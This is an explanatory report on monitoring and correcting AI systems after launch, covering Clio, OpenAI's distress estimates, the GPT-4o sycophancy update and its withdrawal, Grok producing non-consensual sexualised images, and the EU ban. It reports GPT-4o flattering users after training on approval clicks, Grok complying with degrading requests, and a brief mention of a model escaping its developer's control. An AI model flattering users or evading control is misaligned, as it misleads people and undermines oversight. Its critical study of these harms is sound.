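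Clio is also not much use for finding one person planning something terrible, because it picks up only patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that it cannot prove that any kind of behaviour is absent.

### From Clio to outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. It also became the basis of the company's regular reports on AI and the economy. The first report started from about a million conversations over seven days, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

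In 2026, Anthropic made a bigger change by letting outside researchers choose the questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

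The researchers saw only Clio's clusters and counts, so they could not check whether a category matched the conversations in it. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat's users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

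The agreements let the researchers publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company removed or edited under 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly to hide how users had got around its safeguards. This gives outsiders more independence than reading a company's own reports does. But Anthropic chose the groups and ran the analyses. It also left out all its business customers, so an outsider could not have used this pilot to check whether Claude was harming employees through their company's account.

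### Is this surveillance?

A company has to scan harmless conversations with software to find the harmful ones. This is a form of surveillance and is open to strong objections.

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. It also cites research showing that most users do not understand providers' privacy terms. Clicking "I agree" is not enough to meet the standard of informed consent that Friedman and colleagues applied to cookies, because that standard includes comprehension.

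Conversations that a company keeps for monitoring can also leak. In December 2024 a chatbot provider called WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs. Governments may demand access to stored conversations, a concern that came up when Anthropic consulted civil liberties experts about Clio. Software that can find spammers by the similarity of their requests could find political dissidents in the same way. Those who most need to talk about suicide or abuse may decide not to if they know that someone may be watching.

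Developers have responded mainly with technical measures. Analysts using Clio see clusters of conversations, not the conversations themselves, and no private information was found in the final descriptions in a test on 5,000 conversations. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the released data. The specialists identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

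In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and found its layers of protection insufficient against a determined attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one, and that publishing results and giving outside researchers access create more opportunities for attack.

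Some researchers want formal privacy guarantees. The best known is differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that the published results would be almost as likely whether or not any one person's conversation was in the data. Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, thought this was hard to apply to written summaries. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, did it by grouping conversations privately and describing each group through keywords. It did better than a Clio-like system on a simple privacy test. *SHIP* (2026) also produces its summaries under differential privacy.

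These replies deal with the privacy of people whose conversations go into a statistic, but not with what a company may do when it suspects an individual. Differential privacy hides each person's contribution, so it also hides a user who is planning an attack. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Anthropic has to do something like this to ban anybody, but it removes Clio's strongest privacy protections when a user has most to lose.

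Even with a better algorithm, people would have to decide which harms justify reading someone's messages, who should know about it, and how a wrongly suspected user can object. Companies could at least publish how many conversations their staff read, how many accounts they suspended as a result, and how many of those suspensions they reversed on appeal. Users could then judge whether the intrusion was worth it.

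### OpenAI's figures on mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that define these signs and describe good and bad replies. It used the guides to assess real conversations and to train the model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. The table gives OpenAI's figures for an update released on 3 October.

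| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in poor replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Good replies in a hard test, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good replies in the same test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
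| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

A small percentage of users can be a lot of people. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

Besides changing the model, OpenAI made ChatGPT refer people to crisis hotlines more often, suggest breaks in long sessions and move some sensitive conversations to a different model. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for future models. This is a fairly clear case of a developer measuring a problem, changing its product and measuring again.

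These figures are uncertain. If only 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand will flag more healthy people than ill ones. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote and warns that its estimates may change significantly, but its announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true shares are half or twice the reported ones.

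OpenAI also used the same guides to train and grade the model, and a model can learn to give the replies a guide describes whether or not they are right. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, although the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than with the version of GPT-5 that the update replaced.

None of the figures measures what happened to users afterwards, which is their biggest gap. Readers cannot tell from them whether ChatGPT caused the distress, or whether a frightened user who received a better reply then called a doctor. The Decoder, a news site about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had earlier worked to make ChatGPT more human-like and empathetic, which makes the question of cause more pressing.

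Anthropic has tried to study people as well as conversations, by comparing usage data with surveys and interviews of 2,192 Claude users, 624 of whom answered again six months later. Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) reports that the study found no clear link between how much people used Claude and their wellbeing. Among users aged 18 to 24, confidence in their own abilities fell by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, but Anthropic found no evidence that changes in their use explained this. The study did measure the outcome that matters, users' wellbeing, but it is weak evidence that Claude is harmless, because it had no comparison group of non-users, its participants were paid volunteers, and most of them did not answer the second survey.

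Acting on signs of distress can upset people. In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching models for individual messages during emotional conversations. After users reacted strongly, the head of ChatGPT said publicly that the switching was a test of a new safety system and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users would have had less reason to feel deceived if OpenAI had shown them each switch.

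### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's best-documented reversal came in April 2025, after the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its replies were geared towards pleasing people even when it should have disagreed. The replies validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery partly to its training. During training, a scoring system rates the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scoring. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that adding the clicks, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

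Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for it either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update, giving more weight to the automated and A/B test results than to the expert testers' impressions.

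The A/B test was bound to be a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to win. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and a larger trial would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely. A test that counted how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan could have caught the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could act this quickly because it had kept a working earlier version, which is the kind of reversibility van de Poel asks for.

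It is less clear how much credit OpenAI's own monitoring deserves. The company says it was watching early use, internal signals and user feedback. But the flattery was also a big public story, and in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* Willison mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it. A subtler fault, or one that harmed people who did not post about it, might have lasted much longer.

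OpenAI then changed its procedure. It promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. No test at the original launch could have measured that use on that scale, so the case supports the argument for checking values again after release.

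### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone.

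The 0.1% figure understates the demand, because it appears to be a share of all users, and most of them could not have chosen the model. OpenAI had brought it back only for people who paid. The service is so large that 0.1% of its users may still be a few hundred thousand people.

Their reasons varied. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts, found that some people had spent months adapting their work to the model's habits and then lost the benefit of that effort. Some paying customers felt they had lost the right to choose their own tools. Other users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI, which had given fifteen days' notice, of breaking a promise to give "plenty of notice". Notice periods and replacement arrangements are also a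 main theme of *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the protest.

The protests make it harder to judge a system by its stakeholders' values. The protesters were direct stakeholders with a clear preference, but the model they defended was known for telling people what they wanted to hear. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. That is a reason to examine the preference critically, as van de Poel recommends, but it doesn't address the complaint of someone who had only two weeks to rebuild her working routine.

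OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a response to harm, so it is poor evidence that monitoring works. Plaintiffs say that the company watched too little or ignored what it saw. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the complaint alleges that the young woman expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times and that no safety system ever intervened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general also sued the company in October. Courts have yet to test these claims.

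The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* describes another lawsuit, in which an anonymous Californian says her former partner used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. She alleges that OpenAI did flag his account as a threat, but that an employee reviewed it the next day and restored it, although his chat titles included "Violence list expansion". If this is true, the classifier worked but the human review failed. Because the woman did not use the chatbot herself, she was an indirect stakeholder and could not flag its responses with a thumbs-down button. In November she reported the man to OpenAI, which called her report serious but, she says, never contacted her again.

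## How can affected people find harms that operators miss?

A company's logs record what its users do. The woman who says her former partner used ChatGPT to write false reports about her was not the user, so OpenAI's logs would hold his messages but not show how the reports affected her. Other people affected by a system they don't use are also missing from its logs, or appear only in someone else's requests.

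Logs can also end too early to record a harm. A bank's record of a loan application may stop when the bank refuses it, although the applicant could lose her home a year later as a result. The people a system harms seldom know how it treated anyone else. An honest taxpayer under investigation knows that the algorithm got her case wrong, but she can't see how many other honest people it flagged or which ethnic group they belong to. The tax department has those figures but may not know that she is honest. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, add that people may be unsure whether an experience counts as harm until they learn what happened to others.

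### Ways to raise the alarm

| Channel | What it tends to find | What power it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or appeal | A wrong decision in one person's case | It can reverse that decision, but seldom changes the system |
| Incident database | Harms that reach the news | None directly, though regulators and designers can learn from it |
| Outside research | Patterns that people can test for or count without the operator's help | Publicity, and evidence for courts and regulators |
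| Audit by the people affected | Harms that they recognise from their own lives | Publicity, and a reason to organise |
| Worker representation | Faults that staff meet every day, and effects on their pay | Bargaining with the employer |

Complaint systems often settle cases without looking for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics who studied the complaints as a whole found worrying trends, though Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from such analysis. The bureau had the data to find these trends itself, but it had designed the system to get each customer an answer.

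The public can submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news headlines. Most entries in these databases are news events involving any kind of AI system, so they can't show how often a particular system fails. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises incident frameworks for judging each case on its own. On its scale, one sexualised fake image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them would score 4 or 5.

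Outside researchers can look for patterns if they find data that the operator does not control. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos that people regretted seeing, and non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly to the study but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Another group analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that talk of therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Outsiders could have noticed this almost as it happened, a year before OpenAI said that such use had become much more common.

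Users also audit systems informally when they compare experiences on social media. These comparisons helped end an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, with replies funny or shocking enough to share. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of how many people agreed. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe delusions that seemed to come from long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI was much slower to respond publicly to these reports. Dai and colleagues accept that the delusions were harder to fix, but they also think individual stories put less pressure on a company than a visible crowd does.

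Workers who use a system every day are well placed to notice its mistakes. One American hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments, and found types of error that might endanger patients. A hospital can't rewrite a supplier's product, but it can tell staff when not to rely on it and threaten to buy another. A single ride-hailing driver has less power than a hospital, so a project called FairFare pools drivers' pay data. Its statistics helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. Such projects can be short-lived, because many depend on grants. For example, the browser extension UberCheats won praise but no longer exists.

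### Contestability by design

Kars Alfrink and colleagues want designers to plan for objections from the beginning. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes their definition of contestable AI as systems "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". The definition also requires a "procedural relationship" between the people subject to a decision and the people who control the system. This means an objection follows a known route to someone who has to deal with it. Their framework, drawn from a review of earlier research, lists five features that a system should have and six practices for developing it.

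In a contestable system, the tax department might use the letter that opens an investigation to tell the taxpayer that an algorithm selected her, why it did so, and which official can call the investigation off. Taxpayers' groups could also dispute the algorithm, before or after its launch. Some writers on contestability distinguish explaining a decision, which here means showing the taxpayer which entries raised her score, from justifying it, which means giving a good reason to investigate people with such entries. A taxpayer who understands the explanation may still have grounds to object.

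*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) lists several existing ways to object that designers could adapt, including internal review, complaints procedures, and tribunals or courts. People might also object directly through the system's interface. The paper reports early findings that any such process has to be clear and easy to use, and that the right one depends on the kind of decision.

Researchers had not validated Alfrink's contestability framework by 2023, and it gave practitioners few examples to follow. Even if practitioners had better guidance and the department dropped every investigation that somebody successfully appealed, the algorithm would go on flagging the same kinds of people. Those without the time or confidence to appeal would get no benefit. To correct the algorithm, the department would have to study the appeals as a group.

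### Turning separate reports into evidence

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to use individual reports to find harms that operators miss. An administrator collects reports about one system as they arrive and tests, for each group, whether its share of the reports is more than β (beta) times its share of the people subject to the system. The administrator chooses the threshold β.

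If one ethnic group makes up 20% of taxpayers but files 35% of the reports of wrongful investigation, its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of taxpayers. Its members may be wrongfully investigated more often than other taxpayers, or they may be more likely to report it when it happens.

| Group's readiness to report, compared with everyone else | Share of reports expected if harm were equal | Harm rate implied by a 35% share, compared with everyone else |
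|---|---|---|
| Half as ready | 11% | 4.3 times |
| Equally ready | 20% | 2.2 times |
| Twice as ready | 33% | 1.1 times |

The 33% comes from counting each member of the group twice: 0.2 × 2 / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8) = 0.33. So the same 35% could be evidence of serious bias or of almost none.

Dai and colleagues express this as a rule using the report-to-incidence ratio, which is a group's reports divided by its actual cases of harm. If a group's ratio is at most b times the population average, and its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, then it suffers harm at least β/b times as often as average. A group that reports twice as readily as everyone else reports only 1.67 times as readily as the average, because the average includes the group itself. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.67, β/b is 1.05, so the department could conclude only that the group suffers harm at least 5% more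 often than average.

The department cannot work out b from the reports alone. It could estimate b from the random investigations that it already needs for other purposes. These identify some honest people whom the algorithm flagged, and the department could check how many from each group had complained. Without this check, the test can miss the harm. If a group suffers twice as many wrongful investigations but is half as likely to report them, it will still file exactly 20% of the reports. People who distrust the authorities may well be in this position.

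The administrator also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Dai and colleagues try several tests, and the one they favour works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one euro and bets that each new report will come from the group. Every report from the group multiplies his money by 1.8, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group files 20% of the reports, these odds are fair, and his chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%. The department can therefore check as often as it likes and treat 20 euros as an alarm, with no more than that 5% risk of a false alarm.

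If the group's true share of reports is 35%, the gambler's money grows by about 6% per report and reaches 20 euros after about 50 reports. Testing 29 groups at once would raise the limit to 580 euros, which he would reach after about 105 reports. But if members of the group are twice as likely as others to report a harm, fair odds must assume a share of 33%. He would then need nearly 5,000 reports to reach 20 euros, even with the best choice of stake.

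Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. They went through the reports in the order the authorities received them, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set β at 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, by 8 May. Researchers did not confirm until later studies that young men were the worst affected.

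This task was easier than most because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis as a side effect, and because the law requires health professionals and manufacturers to report some cases. A system that relies entirely on volunteers would probably receive fewer reports.

Dai and colleagues' second trial used 2019 mortgage data in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities. They looked at 183,000 people whom three large lenders had turned down and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Nobody had filed any reports, so they simulated them using three reporting patterns. The table gives average results for the betting test.

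| Who reports most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True harm in the flagged group, compared with average | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True harm in the flagged group, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 times | 16,425 | 1.98 times |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 times | 9,977 | 1.89 times |
| Applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 times | 4,629 | 1.76 times |

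The test identified groups that had suffered more harm, even when the people with the weakest grounds for complaint reported most. But the simulation assumed an optimistically high reporting rate. If only 1% of the 183,000 had reported, there would have been 1,830 reports, enough for the lower threshold but far too few for the higher one. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate. They also assume that reports arrive independently, but a social media campaign could produce hundreds in an afternoon.

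### Undressing people with Grok

The public quickly heard reports of harm from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Some users told it to remove the clothes of real women and children. The people in the pictures had not asked Grok for anything, and an operator that judged the feature by its popularity could have considered it a success.

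People complained soon after the button appeared, and journalists and campaigners took up the issue. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January (444, *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of them were child sexual abuse images.

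EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of the three assessments X had published considered Grok, the part of the service that caused the harm, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X first responded with a statement in early January, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), that threatened consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content. By mid-January, X had announced that it was blocking Grok from producing sexualised images in public posts, with further limits in unnamed places where such images are illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines, which had blocked Grok, let it return. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, welcomed the changes but had already opened an investigation, and the European Commission announced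 its own on 26 January.

The limits worked only in part. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* reports a test by nine Reuters reporters, who gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in large numbers, but in private use Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. At the end of the month it complied with 29 of 43 requests. A fall of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

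The January limits may also have made the remaining harm harder to study. Anyone could count the images Grok posted publicly on X, but outsiders cannot see what it makes in a private chat unless somebody shares it.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some disappeared after WIRED asked about them. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had taken the preliminary view that xAI might have broken the law by not building in protections from the start, and had not yet seen evidence that the newer limits worked.

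Regulators were slow to reach conclusions. Ofcom was still deciding in October, nine months after opening its investigation, whether X had broken the law. It had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content, and how X handled their reports. By then the company had also stopped British users of the separate Grok service from generating, viewing or sharing pornography, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

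### The European ban

The EU changed its law before it finished its investigation. An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and includes a ban that has applied since 2 December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, companies may not sell AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also may not sell systems that lack reasonable safety measures against producing such material, and deployers may not use a system to produce it.

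The rule about safety measures matters most for products like Grok because it does not depend on what the developer intended. 444 cites a law firm's view that the rule can cover ordinary image generators if people can predictably produce such pictures with them without substantial technical changes. A company could then be at fault for how people foreseeably use its product, which is close to van de Poel's view that recurring harm creates a duty to redesign.

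National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. But nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, as UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. It is too early to tell whether the ban will reduce the number of images.

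### Should the people harmed have to do the work?

Reporting takes time and can be painful. A woman who suspects somebody has made sexual images of her has to search for them, look at them and describe them to a stranger, perhaps once for every website. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, object that European rules depend on victims to do this. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 46 women and four men appeared in sexual fakes or were associated with them. Eight of these members, all women, had fake images still online. The rest had looser connections, such as a page that placed a link to an undressing app beside a politician's portrait.

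Their study also partly answers the objection, since researchers did the searching so that politicians did not have to. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act on their own initiative too, and to judge their success by how much harm they prevent rather than by how many images they have removed. In Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, likewise says that removing content afterwards is not nearly enough.

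Dai and colleagues defend reporting partly on democratic grounds. They argue that people should be able to object to an AI system after launch, just as they can withdraw their consent to a government after an election. This is a good argument for a right to report, but operators should still look for harm themselves. They can also seek out affected people, as Amsterdam did when it consulted welfare recipients about an algorithm.

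How much an operator should rely on reports depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Grok's rivals refused the reporters' requests, so xAI could have foreseen what an image editor without such safeguards would do and tested the feature before launch, without needing reports from thousands of women. When nobody has thought of a harm, the people who experience it may be the only ones who know about it. The operator can make reporting easier for them with a button beside each decision and a form that non-users can fill in. It could also pay for reports that prove correct, although payment would attract false ones.

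## How can a system in use be restricted, withdrawn or redesigned?

An operator that finds a harm has many options short of switching the system off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The options range from blocking individual users to destroying the model. O'Brien and colleagues had catastrophes in mind, such as a chatbot helping someone design a dangerous pathogen, but most of the steps would also work for a biased tax algorithm.

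### From a warning to withdrawal

The steps below run roughly from mildest to strongest. The examples are invented.

| Step | What the tax department might do | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell inspectors which flags are often wrong | A way to reach everyone who relies on the system |
| Limit on users | Let only trained staff use the chatbot | Accounts that show who is using it |
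| Limit on volume | Cap the number of flags each week | A counter, and a rule for which cases go first |
| Limit on features | Stop the chatbot from changing payment plans | A separate switch for each feature |
| Limit on purposes | Use the score to request documents, but not to freeze refunds | Terms of use, and a way to notice when someone breaks them |
| Human sign-off | Have an inspector approve each investigation | Trained people with the time and authority to refuse |
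| Rollback | Go back to last year's version | A stored copy with its settings, and proof that it still runs |
| Suspension | Let inspectors select declarations by hand | A fallback that works |
| Withdrawal | End the project | A contract that the department can end, and a plan for the records |

The order is only rough, because a limit on users fully suspends the system for anyone it excludes. Operators can also combine steps. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a list of customers, such as emergency services, who could not safely lose access, so that a developer can cut off everyone else. This is harder when people use a model through another firm's product, because the developer may know the firm but not its users.

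Warnings are easy to issue, but they don't fix the fault. A taxpayer who learns that the algorithm is unreliable still has to answer the letter it prompted. Human sign-off can be just as ineffective. If ten inspectors have to approve 1,400 flags a week, each has about 17 minutes per case, which is too little to check a complicated declaration.

Even when one organisation withdraws a system, others may go on using it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had ended with an organisation giving the algorithm up. One of these algorithms was PredPol, which police used to predict crime. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and went on selling to other cities.

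### What newer plans add

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample plan in which one person, the incident commander, is accountable for the decision to take a model offline. An engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. Before changing anything, staff copy the logs, the model and its databases, because a language model may not give the same answer twice and nobody could reconstruct what happened without the copies. Copying first makes sense if it takes minutes, but a tax department should not keep freezing refunds while it gathers evidence.

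Under the plan, staff then contain the faulty part, for example by clearing a chatbot's stored memory, quarantining the documents it draws on, or disconnecting its tools. They bring the service back in stages, watch it more closely than before, and regularly practise restoring it from backups. The framework counts bias and drift as incidents, but its six sample playbooks all cover attacks, such as tampering with training data, so the department would have to write its own plan for accidental faults.

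In *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, Japan's AI Safety Institute (2026) judges an organisation's readiness by how well it can observe a system and how well it can control it. An organisation that can stop a system but can't see what went wrong is likely to stop more of it than necessary. If the department's logs showed that one exemption was causing the bias, it could send only the declarations involving that exemption to inspectors. Without such logs, it would have to suspend the whole algorithm.

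The power to act is often spread over several organisations. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a model's provider may need to revoke access, stop further training or restore an earlier version, while a deployer may need to disable its own applications. A tax department using a supplier's model can therefore disconnect it without the supplier's permission, but can't repair it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) adds that companies providing computing power could cut off a model that had escaped its developer's control.

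### Is the fallback any better?

Suspending a flawed system helps only if people are better off with whatever replaces it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to screen scans for cancer. Of every 100 patients who have the disease, the tool misses 10, and doctors reading the scans without it miss 20. Suspending the tool would double the number of missed cancers.

The hospital may still need to act. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients are under 75, and the tool performs much worse for older people.

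| What the hospital does | Missed, under 75 (80 patients) | Missed, 75 and over (20 patients) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tool for everyone | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Goes back to doctors for everyone | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Uses the tool for under-75s and doctors for the rest | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Has doctors recheck every scan the tool clears | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |

The last row assumes that doctors and the tool make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to overlook the same tumours, the total could be as high as 6. Rechecking also takes nearly as much of the doctors' time as reading every scan by hand, and it will probably send more healthy people for further tests. If the hospital has too few doctors for rechecking, it can limit the tool to younger patients, which is better than keeping it for everyone or suspending it.

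The figure of 20 also needs checking. It may date from a time when doctors read scans by hand every day, and there may now be fewer doctors, who may be out of practice. If they could read only half of the scans in time, they would miss 10 of the 50 patients whose scans they read and all of the other 50, or 60 in total. An operator should therefore keep measuring its fallback along with the system. In the tax department's case, inspectors selecting by hand may be more biased than the algorithm.

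Sometimes going without a system does little harm. When people were using Grok to undress others in photographs, suspending the feature would have left users with a social network that had no AI image editor. In such a case the operator should suspend the feature first and investigate afterwards.

The comparison also has moral limits. For the hospital, both options risk the same kind of harm to the same kind of people. But the tax department cannot simply weigh unfair suspicion of one ethnic group against lost revenue, because it should respect fairness. It can still compare the algorithm's unfairness with that of its inspectors.

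### Thresholds set in advance

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide before launch which findings will trigger which steps. In one of their examples, the trigger is evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting and decides to limit the model to safety-critical customers and return everyone else to the previous model until it has dealt with the problem.

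The main purpose of such a threshold is to stop people who would lose by the decision from swaying it. A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Its contracts may promise near-constant service, which puts the company under pressure to restart the model too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues advise writing exceptions into these contracts. Managers who have spent years on a project can also easily persuade themselves that a bad result is a fluke.

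Thresholds also save time. In another hypothetical scenario, a model starts giving strange answers at night. Once users have marked more than 3% of replies as unsatisfactory, service stops automatically for most customers. The plan allows the security team's leader to shut the model down completely without waking the senior managers.

If thresholds are too low, the operator will keep stopping a system that works. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest low thresholds for gentle steps and high ones for drastic steps. The tax department could apply this to the betting test for complaints by requiring human sign-off once the gambler's one euro has grown to 5, and suspending the algorithm at 20. If nothing is wrong, the chance of ever requiring sign-off is at most 20%, and the chance of ever suspending the algorithm is at most 5%. The department can require sign-off on weaker evidence because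 doing so by mistake takes up only some of the inspectors' time.

Restarting the algorithm also requires a threshold, which must be stricter than the one for suspending it. If the department suspends the algorithm at a gap of 4 percentage points between ethnic groups and restarts it at 3.9, it may end up switching the algorithm on and off every few months because of chance changes in the gap.

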